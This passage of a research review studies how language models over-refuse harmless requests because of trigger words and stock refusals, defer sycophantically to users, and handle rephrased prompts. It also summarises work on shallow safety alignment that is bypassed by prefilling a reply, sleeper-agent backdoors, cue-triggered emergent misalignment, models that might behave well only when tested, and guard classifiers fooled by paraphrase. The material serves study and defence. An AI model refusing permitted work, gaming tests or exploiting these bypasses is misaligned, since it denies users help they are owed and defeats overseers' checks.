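Over-correction matters more if it affects claims from experts, textbooks and software tools as well as unsupported opinions. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding claims to multiple-choice questions and varying the source. In half of the cases, the model's original answer was right and the claim was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

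Claude Opus 5 appeared far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, but it resisted good evidence almost as much as bare opinion. Opus adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet. When the same claims came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Differences in the models' initial confidence might explain some of this gap, but a similar link appeared within single models. Instructions to resist the user also made models less willing to follow reliable sources, even though the instructions didn't mention other sources.

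The researchers then looked for the cause in two open models. They used only examples of sycophancy to pick 1,000 weights out of billions, then set those weights to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. A separate search for the weights responsible for updating on reliable sources picked about a third of the same ones. Repeating the sycophancy search with new examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

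The models took some account of reliability. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record, and when a user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, they mostly sided with the source. A training method could build on this ability, but invariance training does not reward it, because the target answer stays the same however good the user's evidence is.

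Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, argues that the trade-off comes partly from cutting replies short. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and let them write a reply before answering again. If a is the model's first accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then accuracy changes by

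(1 − a)c − ak

A challenge therefore raises accuracy when the model's initial accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, which puts the break-even accuracy at 76%. Its initial accuracy was below that, and it rose from 66.0% to 71.7%.

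The challenge contained no information about which answer was right, so the gain can't have come from new evidence. Lee's models gave their first answers without any reasoning, and the longer replies may have let them work the question out. A model that reasons before its first answer might gain less. But a model trained to hold its position after every challenge would lose these corrections. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B without letting it reason, the strongest setting stopped it from abandoning right answers but cut its correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. Lee used models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to Opus 5.

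### Measuring only the excess

To tell excessive deference from sensible updating, testers need to know how much of the shift in a model's answer the evidence explains. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (*BASIL*, 2025) asked models to estimate probabilities, such as the likelihood of a negotiation outcome, using three versions of each prompt. One contained no opinion, one included a third party's opinion, and one presented the same opinion as the user's. If a model shifts more for the user than for the third party, the extra shift is a better measure of sycophancy than the whole shift.

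The share of the shift that was specific to the user differed greatly between models. GPT-4o-mini's total shift would move an estimate of 50% to about 60%, but more than four fifths of it also occurred when the opinion came from a third party. Llama 3.2 3B hardly moved for the third party, so nearly all of its shift was specific to the user. An ordinary sycophancy test would count both shifts as sycophancy.

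Atwell and colleagues also compared each estimate with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own stated probabilities. Sycophancy usually increased the error when the model had already adjusted its estimate too far, and reduced it when the model had not adjusted far enough. They regard the second result as right for the wrong reason, but it still means that removing sycophancy from a model that adjusts too little can make its estimates worse. Their Bayesian answer is also limited, because they calculate it from the other evidence in the prompt and give the opinion no weight.

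One of their remedies fine-tunes a model on its most Bayesian estimates, with and without opinions in the prompt. In Llama 3.2 1B, this removed about 90% of the extra shift in estimates that occurred when an opinion was the user's rather than a third party's. But the model's estimates also began to shift in response to third parties' opinions, which they had not done before, and the total shift fell by only a third. The estimates therefore depended less on who held an opinion, but opinions still affected them.

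In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) try to remove the evidence from the prompts instead. They chose 349 claims on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and discarded prompts that offered new evidence. Their score is 0 if the model's expressed belief doesn't move with the user's, and 20 if it moves about a fifth as far as the user's on a log-odds scale. A negative score would mean the model's expressed belief moves away from the user's.

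Current flagship models scored between about 0 (Claude Fable 5) and 28 (GLM-5.2) in conversation, and between 17 and 70 when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true. On average, these models don't automatically distrust users, and most still defer too much. A score of 0 is close to ideal on this test because the prompts contain so little evidence, but it doesn't show whether the model would change its answer for a user who had evidence.

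### Claims the model cannot check

Similar problems arise when a user gives a reason for a request. A user may say that they are a nurse, that the material is for a novel, or that a company has hired them to test its security. Any of these claims might change the right response or might be a pretext.

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) sorts such cases by type of task. It says that medical guidance should vary with a patient's age, other illnesses and pregnancy, and that tutoring should vary with what a student knows. Where factual correctness, safety or compliance is at stake, it says that equivalent requests should get the same output whoever makes them. But many requests fall under both headings. For example, whether a drug is safe to take is a safety question, and the right answer can depend on whether the person asking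 is pregnant.

A model shouldn't ignore a claim just because it can't check it. It can't check that someone takes warfarin, but it should still warn them about ibuprofen. Context can also change what a good answer contains. A nurse asking about overdoses may need treatment thresholds, while someone in distress needs a different kind of help. For a novel, the model can often write a tense laboratory scene without including working instructions. BCT can't teach this kind of partial help if it trains the model to answer the wrapped prompt with the plain refusal it gave to the clean one. And if the model always ignores claimed authority, people doing legitimate security work will get less help than they should every time.

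The opposing view is strongest where a mistake would be disastrous. Let p be the probability that the user intends harm, H the cost of helping such a user and B the benefit of helping an honest one. The model should help only if

p × H < (1 − p) × B

Suppose honest users are five times as likely as malicious ones to claim a certain profession. The claim should then lower p in every case, but it changes the decision only in some cases.

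| Harm compared with benefit | p before the claim | p after the claim | Help only if p is below | Does the claim change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20% | 4.8% | 9.1% | Yes |
| 10,000 times | 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% | No |

A model can therefore be right to give the same refusal with and without the claim, even though the claim is evidence. The factor of five is also unlikely to last, because anyone can type "I'm a nurse", and people with harmful aims will do so once they learn that it works. A user who offers an opinion on a history question usually has no motive to mislead the model.

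This argument supports ignoring only claims meant to get the model to allow more. Someone who mentions that they want to poison a relative has little reason to make it up, so the model should take the remark seriously even though it can't verify it. A model that had learned to ignore all wrappers would miss the warning. The jailbreak pairs described earlier wouldn't correct this, because none of their wrappers turns a harmless-looking request into a dangerous one.

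Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a model should give to claimed expertise, saying this depends on the system's role and the stakes. For differences between groups of users, Pres and colleagues suggest that users should state their own preferences, and that the model should not infer them from protected attributes such as race. That works for tastes and values, where a false statement mostly affects the person making it, but it doesn't settle whether the model should believe a claim of authority.

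In an appendix, Pres and colleagues consider two broader objections to consistency training. The first is that if a reward model trained on human judgements decides what counts as consistent, the trained model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and people are easily persuaded by plausible explanations. The second is that strong pressure to behave the same way everywhere could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself. It might then recognise when it is being tested and behave well only during tests. Pres and colleagues consider neither objection decisive. They expect models that describe their own behaviour reliably to be easier to oversee, but still recommend tests for deception. Better self-description could reveal that a model had ignored a user's claim, but a developer would still have to judge whether the claim deserved any weight.

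## Refusals set off by words rather than by intent

A nurse's unproved claim is at least weak evidence about the request it accompanies, but models also refuse because of words that are no evidence of harm. In 2023, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, refused to answer "Where can I buy a can of coke?" because it treated this as a question about illegal drugs.

Refusal training makes such mistakes likely because most of the wording of a harmful request is harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. The model is trained to refuse, but nothing in the loss marks which words made the request harmful. The model may link the refusal to the fakery, as intended, but it may also link it to "create a video" or even "Can you help me", which would then become refusal triggers.

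Training can also make a model more cautious about everything, which raises its refusal rate on harmless requests whether or not they contain alarming words. To distinguish this general caution from a trigger, a tester needs to compare harmless requests that contain alarming words with harmless requests that don't. If training raises the refusal rate from 5% to 45% on harmless requests that contain "kill", and from 5% to 15% on those that don't, general caution accounts for 10 points of the 40-point rise in the first group and the trigger for the other 30. If both rates had risen to 45%, there would be no evidence of a trigger.

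### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this problem with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Some use an alarming word in another sense, as in killing a Python process. Others involve a harmless target, such as a fish to be gutted, or are set in a video game. The test also includes 200 harmful questions, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible (killing a person instead of a Python process), so that a model can't do well on the whole test by answering everything.

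Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. It partly refused another 21.6%, for example by declining to suggest harmful activities and then listing good ways to kill time at an airport. A small model from Mistral answered 98% of the harmless questions, but also 64% of the harmful ones. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless questions, mostly ones about the private details of fictional characters, and fully answering only one harmful question.

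Röttger and colleagues think the likely cause of these refusals is lexical overfitting, in which a model relies on a crude rule such as refusing any prompt that contains "killing". A model could learn this rule if "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training. They couldn't check, because Meta had not published the training data.

Some of their results also point to other causes. When they removed Llama 2's system prompt, a standing instruction that emphasised safety, full refusals fell from 38% to 14% although the weights stayed the same. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, the model identified the setting as a game but still refused. Röttger and colleagues suggest that it may be worth refusing some harmless requests about fiction, because people use fictional settings to disguise harmful ones.

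XSTest soon became too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions, and introduces a much larger, machine-generated test. Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts meant to trigger refusals in other models. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, from which the researchers took a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. They added 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

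Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both refusal rates put the models in the same order. This is strong evidence of a trade-off, but not evidence that particular words trigger refusals, since a model that was more cautious in general would also refuse more of both.

The trade-off varies between models. Refusals on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7% across successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. GPT-4 Turbo also refused 12.7% of the hard subset and was much safer, although it may have had an advantage because it was one of the three judges.

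Some refusals on the hard subset may be correct. In a check against expert labels, the judges passed 16% of the harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts they kept are harmful, which in a set of 80,000 is up to 1,440 prompts, more than the entire hard subset. These harmful prompts are probably concentrated in the hard subset, since it contains the prompts that several leading models refuse.

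### Refusals in current models

Anthropic publishes test results for its new Claude models in reports called system cards. It describes "very low rates of over-refusal" in the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on requests that touch on its usage policy, users' wellbeing or bias, and again describes over-refusal as rare in the card for Mythos 5.1. On cybersecurity coding tests, however, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

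The highest recent figures come from classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous uses and block them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two outside evaluations of Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on questions about biology and cybersecurity. These blocks make the system less useful, but they don't show what the model learned from refusal training. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5.

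OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its safety overview of the model. The stricter treatment depends on who is asking rather than on any particular word.

### How refusing spreads between similar prompts

Every prompt passes through the same weights, so training on one prompt also changes a model's replies to others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use this fact to explain over-refusal. Take one training step on a harmful prompt x whose target reply begins with the token y, for example "Sorry". For another prompt x′, the log-probabilities of the possible first tokens change by approximately

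Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A model gives every token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores after the prompt x. Training pushes these scores in the direction −G, which is up for "Sorry" and down for other tokens. The matrix K, called a kernel, measures how far the same weight changes move the scores after x′. The term A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

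The kernel is

K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ

where J(x) holds the derivative of every score with respect to every weight. K is large when the scores for the two prompts depend on the same weights, and zero when they depend on entirely different ones. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of the reply, because it largely determines whether the rest is a refusal.

A toy model with a single refusal score shows the effect. The score is the sum of one weight for each phrase in the prompt, and all the weights start at zero. A training step towards a refusal adds 1 to the weight of every phrase in the prompt, and a step towards an answer subtracts 1. The kernel between two prompts is the number of phrases they share. The table shows the scores after one step towards refusing the first prompt, and again after one step towards answering the second.

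| Prompt | Phrases shared with the first prompt | Score after the refusal step | Score after the answer step |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I / kill / a person? | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| How do I / kill / a Python process? | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| How do I / stop / a Python process? | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Name / three colours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the refusal step, the harmful question has a refusal score of 3, and the harmless question about killing a Python process has a score of 2. Training the model to name three colours would not lower the Python question's score, because the two prompts share no phrases. Training it to answer the Python question does lower that score, and leaves "a person" as the only phrase that raises a prompt's score. But it also cuts the harmful question's score from 3 to 1, because learning to answer one prompt makes the model more likely to answer similar ones, just as learning to refuse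 one makes it more likely to refuse similar ones.

Real kernels are too large to compute in full, so Lu and colleagues approximated their size. They compared 25 harmful and 25 pseudo-harmful prompts from XSTest with 25 ordinary instructions. The kernel between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts was particularly large and hardly changed during refusal training. Part of this similarity comes from the test itself, because XSTest's harmful questions are light edits of its harmless ones. The size of a kernel also doesn't show the direction of the effect, but refusals did spread. Early in training, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms, so general caution increased too.

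### Separating the prompts before teaching refusals

If refusals spread because harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts are too similar inside the model, a developer can try to separate them before refusal training. Lu and colleagues did this with a contrastive training stage that used 250 pseudo-harmful and 500 harmful prompts and changed only about the first half of the model's layers. The loss pulled together the activations of prompts of the same kind and pushed apart those of different kinds, giving more weight to pairs that were harder to separate. They then did ordinary refusal training, with 1,000 refusals among 20,000 general instructions.

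The contrastive loss acts on activations, while the kernel depends on derivatives. To connect them, Lu and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions

‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c · h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + Δ

Here h is the activations at the chosen layer, Q is a matrix that weights them, c is a constant and Δ is a small remainder. Making the activations less similar lowers this upper limit. That alone doesn't guarantee a smaller kernel, but the measured kernel between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts did shrink substantially. The pseudo-harmful prompts in this measurement came from the same 250 used in the contrastive stage, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement on new prompts would be.

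The results on prompts from other tests are better evidence. The table shows the share of OR-Bench's hard prompts that each model answered, and the share of replies to harmful prompts that a separate model judged safe. In the "examples added" columns, the same 250 pseudo-harmful prompts were used as ordinary training examples instead.

| Model | OR-Bench answered: refusal training only | Examples added | Contrastive stage first | Safe replies: refusal training only | Examples added | Contrastive stage first |
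|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

The contrastive stage reduced over-refusal with little or no loss of safety, and reduced it more than adding the same prompts as examples did. The models also answered more prompts on three other tests not used in training. General ability declined somewhat. Llama-3-8B's score on a set of difficult school science questions fell from 56% to 51%, and a judge preferred its replies in only 46% of comparisons with the model that had refusal training.

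### Requests with the harm removed

Xue and colleagues tested for triggers more directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to make them harmless, then checked whether a model still refused them. For example, GPT-4o changed a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents into one for the steps to access the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". The researchers kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it.

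They used a version of Llama 3 8B that other developers had altered to remove its refusals, and it refused just 4% of the rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, which gives a loss of the form

L = α L_refusals + (1 − α) L_answers

With α at 0.2, so that refusals had the smaller weight, the model still refused 71%.

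The model refused less often as the wording moved further from the training requests. It still refused 71% of paraphrases that kept all the details, but the rate fell to 64% when GPT-4o could drop one detail and to 45% when it could drop as many as it liked. By that last stage, the filing-cabinet request had become "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment." The kernel account predicts this decline, although the last versions are also vaguer and milder than the first.

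### A small set of matched examples

The proposed remedy is to use the rewritten requests, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a standard collection. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", and counted a harmful request as fulfilled if the response contained no such phrase. The table gives the results for the same Llama 3 model.

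| Test | Before refusal training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests (Koala) refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Grade-school maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database coding tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
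| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but they also led the model to fulfill more harmful requests. The toy model shows the same tradeoff when training on the Python question lowers the score of the harmful one. Similarity between prompts also causes the opposite effect. When Xue and colleagues trained on the reworded versions with one detail dropped, the share of ordinary requests refused rose from 21% to 55%, and the share of SORRY-Bench requests fulfilled fell from 8.0% to 3.5%.

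In Xue and colleagues' results for the type of training shown here, no refusal rate is below the baseline, although they also write that their method brings refusals below it. Every rate for Llama 3 rose. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, one rate stayed at 0% and the rest rose. Rates fell below the baseline only in two cases, both with other training methods.

The maths problems raise a more serious doubt about the trigger explanation. They have almost nothing in common with a request to steal documents, yet the model trained with generic examples refused 96% of them. If the 71% refusal rate on the rewritten harmful requests comes from the same training mix, refusals rose by about 67 points on those requests and 96 points on maths, which, by the comparison described earlier, is evidence of general caution and not of a trigger.

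The generic training may also have caused more refusals than such training usually does. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a similar mix of 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 refusals, and it still answered 59% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. The model in Xue and colleagues' experiment answered 0.2%. The starting models were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the 248 matched examples would have a smaller advantage over a better generic run.

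A second experiment by Xue and colleagues gives clearer support for selective refusals. They trained the same Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward for safe replies. After training with generic examples, it refused none of the maths problems and 2% of the database tasks, but 98% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. General caution can't explain this difference. The model had linked refusing to something in the alarming prompts, whether particular words or whole topics. Matched examples reduced OR-Bench refusals to 57%, but the model also fulfilled 25% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests, up from 8%, a larger increase than in the first experiment.

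### Stock refusals and the words they attach to

The wording of the refusals in the training data also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a safety training set into a stock opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that", and the reasons that follow. They trained four base models (not previously trained as assistants) on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the replies to the harmful requests.

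Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless XSTest questions after training on stock openings followed by reasons, and 71% after training on the same reasons without the openings. Removing the openings raised the other three models' scores by 24 to 28 percentage points. A reply that hedged so much that it never answered the question counted as a failure.

Removing the openings had little effect on safety. Llama fulfilled 2% of one set of plain harmful requests whether or not its training included the openings, while on another set removing them raised the figure from 2% to 6%. On four sets of harder requests, including jailbreaks, it fulfilled an average of 21% with the openings and 20% without them. The averages for the other models also differed by only one percentage point. A model trained on reasons alone still declines harmful requests, but it explains the danger instead of apologising.

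Training on more stock refusals made over-refusal worse. Llama answered 48% of the XSTest questions after training on 256 stock openings with no reasons, and 16% after training on 2,048. When it was trained on reasons without stock openings, it answered about 70% regardless of the number of examples.

Length doesn't explain the difference, because Llama still answered 74% of the questions when each reason was cut to one sentence, about as long as a stock opening. The apology itself doesn't fully explain it either. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama's score dropped from 71% to 44%. The general instructions in the training mix did not have this opening, so it distinguished the safety examples from them. The model plausibly learned to predict from the prompt whether to use such an opening, and after writing one, continued in the pattern of the safety examples.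 When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, it thanked the user and recommended a plumber. Llama scored higher with fifteen varied refusal openings (55%) than with a fixed one.

The most direct causal test of a word trigger is in the paper's appendix. Kim and Kim chose five words, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained five versions of each model on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, the stock opening appeared only in the replies to about 51 requests that contained one of the words. The other replies gave only reasons. They then tested every version on 50 harmless questions for each word.

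The table compares each version with a model trained on reasons alone. It shows the average drop in the share of harmless questions answered, first for the word that came with stock openings and then for the other four words.

| Model | Fall for the targeted word | Fall for the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 19.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.2 points | 8.6 points |
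| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8 points | 6.7 points |

The share of questions answered fell for the targeted word in all 20 cases, by 17 points on average, compared with 6 for the other words. In 18 of the 20 cases, the version that targeted a word answered fewer questions containing it than any of the other four versions, and in the remaining two it tied for the fewest. The versions used the same harmful requests and differed only in where the stock opening was placed, so the placement must have caused the difference.

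Some of the fall was not specific to the targeted word, and most of that came from questions about money. Llama answered 60% of these after training on reasons alone, but 42% in every version that targeted a different word. Without the money questions, the average fall is 16 points for the targeted word and 3.5 for the others. Each percentage for a single word is based on 50 questions, so the individual figures are noisy, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

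The experiment doesn't fully separate words from topics, because harmful requests containing "drug" are also about drugs. A further analysis by Kim and Kim suggests that the words themselves matter. They blanked out one word of a prompt at a time and measured how much this changed Llama's uncertainty about the first word of its reply. After training with stock openings, risky-looking words had the most influence in 48 of 79 XSTest questions. After training on reasons alone, words central to the meaning had the most influence in 78 of the 79.

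### What this implies for rephrased harmful prompts

These experiments all concern ordinary refusal training. None trained a model on several rephrasings of the same harmful request, so any conclusion drawn from them about consistency training is an inference.

The jailbreak pairs used for BCT also had only refusals as targets, so the model may have learned to refuse when it sees certain words. This could explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to answer fewer XSTest questions after the training. A tester could check whether the new refusals are mainly to questions that share words with the harmful training requests.

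Training on rephrased prompts should change which cues trigger refusals. In the toy model, training on ten rewordings of the filing-cabinet request would add 10 to the weight of "filing cabinet" if it appears in all ten, but only 1 to the weight of a phrase that appears once. Varied wording would therefore weaken the link between refusing and any incidental phrase, but not the link between refusing and the topic, which all the rewordings share. If the developer reused one wrapper with 100 different harmful requests, the wrapper's weight would rise by 100, more than that of any topic inside it, and it would become the strongest trigger.

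The training targets also affect over-refusal. If a model usually opens its refusals with the same apology, nearly every BCT target on such data will start with that apology. Kim and Kim's results suggest that developers could reduce over-refusal by removing the apology and keeping the reasons for refusing. But the harmful requests in their training data were all plain, so it is uncertain whether this would work when a model trains on wrapped prompts.

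## Invariance that stops at the rephrasings seen in training

A model can be consistent only across the kinds of rewording used in its training. This narrow stability can arise in more than one way.

Suppose a developer trains a model to give the same warning in response to twenty wordings of "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?", all English questions that begin "Can I take" or "May I take". The model could reach a low loss by memorising the twenty wordings. It could also learn a rule about form, such as giving the warning whenever a question begins that way and mentions warfarin, or a rule about meaning, which is to warn anyone who asks about combining the two drugs. The table shows how the model would respond to prompts outside the training data in each case.

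| New prompt | Memorised wordings | Rule about form | Rule about meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May I take ibuprofen if I'm on warfarin?" | As before training | Warning | Warning |
| "on warfarin, bad knee, ibuprofen ok??" | As before training | As before training | Warning |
| The same question in Swahili | As before training | As before training | Warning |
| "Can I take vitamin D with warfarin?" | As before training | Warning, wrongly | No warning |

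A model with the rule about form misses the question when it is written in a text-message style, and gives the ibuprofen warning to someone asking about vitamin D. A test that uses only new wordings of the original question would reveal only the first failure. Real models probably learn some mixture of the three lessons, since training on one prompt also shifts the replies to similar ones. If Han and colleagues are right that fixed training replies lead models to memorise surface features, BCT should teach more of the first two than OPCT does.

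### Safety training that changes the first few words

Training can also change only a small part of a model's replies. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models and found that the training had mostly changed the first few tokens of the reply. After those tokens, the trained model continued much as the base model would have. Someone who can supply the opening words of a reply therefore bypasses most of what the training changed.

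The loss helps explain this. Suppose the target reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that", and the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 but gives "can't" a probability of 0.9 after "Sorry, I". The loss on each token is −log of its probability, which pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 minus that probability. Training therefore pushes "Sorry" up about ten times as hard as "can't". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops this into a theorem that updates at later positions are small, and stay small over many training steps, because the base model already tends to continue a reply in the way it started. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive a training signal from many positions.

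BCT on jailbreak data minimises the same kind of sum over the tokens of a refusal, so its effect may well be shallow too. OPCT also corrects the model's own bad openings, so it is more likely to affect later tokens.

Shallow training can still generalise across rewordings. A model could recognise a harmful request in any wording but act on that only in the first word of its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found some support for this. The researchers took harmful replies and inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of a model's turn. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text, more clearly the further the reply had gone. The models still had the information, but their safety training had not taught them to act on it that late.

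Newer methods affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 after ordinary preference training and 9.0 after training in stages, so even ordinary training had some effect well beyond the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its method has the model assess a request before deciding, and most of the change from training then appears in that assessment and around the decision.

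### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Models that refuse harmful requests in one grammatical form have sometimes failed to refuse them in another. More detailed evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. A plausible explanation is that some adversarial prompts resembled the trigger closely enough to set off the bad behaviour. A model can avoid the penalty on those prompts by giving up the behaviour or by becoming stricter about what counts as the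 trigger. Both changes produce the same loss and the same results on any test that leaves out the exact trigger.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that ordinary training data can create such conditions without anyone planting a trigger. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. Adding harmless examples to the training data seems to prevent this. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes containing poison and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. But when they changed a message about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

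The effect was larger with insecure code. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful replies, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python strings, a format that resembled the coding data. Code-related cues also brought back misaligned answers in models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples.

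A third remedy is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't become a habit elsewhere. This also worked on standard questions, but prompts similar in form to the training instruction brought the misbehaviour back, even when they had the opposite meaning, as you would expect if the model had learned a rule about form. Training on the model's own replies and including written reasoning in the training data each reduced the problem, but neither removed it.

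Dubiński and colleagues did not train on paraphrases, so their results don't measure how often consistency training fails in this way. They do show that a model can answer a whole set of standard questions cleanly because those questions lack a cue, and that adding thousands of good examples without the cue may not help.

### Guard models and unfamiliar styles

Paraphrase training has generalized better in guard models, classifiers that check a chatbot's output for harmful text. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained six open guard models that each estimate the probability that a reply is safe. Before this training, rewording a reply often reversed the verdict. Half of the replies that Llama Guard 3 8B confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe.

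The training needs no human labels. It takes n paraphrases of a reply, computes a shared target p̂ from the guard's own scores p₁ to pₙ, and minimises

L = (1/n) Σ | pᵢ − p̂ |

When the target p̂ was the average score, verdicts often flipped least, but the guards drifted towards rating everything safe and became less accurate on replies that people had labelled. This drift is a mild version of always giving the same answer. Pinneri and Louizos had more success with a target that resists outliers. It is the 25th percentile of the scores if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th otherwise.

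With this target, the rate of flipped verdicts fell by about 58% on average and accuracy rose by about 2.5%, both in relative terms. The average gain in accuracy was about 1.6 percentage points. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

Pinneri and Louizos then reworded replies in styles absent from the training data, namely legal jargon, mock Shakespeare, melodrama and pirate talk. They grouped the replies by whether each guard rated them confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe, which gives 18 comparisons across the six guards. After training, the flip rate fell in 14 comparisons and rose in four, three of them for replies rated confidently safe. Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate on those replies, for example, rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. The groups appear to depend on each guard's current scores, so they may contain different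 replies before and after training, which makes small changes hard to interpret.

The benefit therefore extended only partly to new styles. Every trained guard still changed its verdict on more than half of the ambiguous replies when the style was unfamiliar, compared with roughly 30% on average for ordinary paraphrases.

### Were the guard model's paraphrases sound?

A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, generated the paraphrases and checked whether each one kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested this check on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs that passed were close to equivalent according to those ratings.

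That figure makes the judge look worse than it probably was in use, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were close to equivalent in the first place. The judge accepted 57% of those and 10% of the others. If 90% of the generated paraphrases were sound, the share of sound ones among those it accepted would be

0.9 × 0.57 / (0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.10) ≈ 0.98

This assumes that errors in generated paraphrases are as easy to spot as the differences in the test pairs. A dropped condition or an added adjective may be harder to spot.

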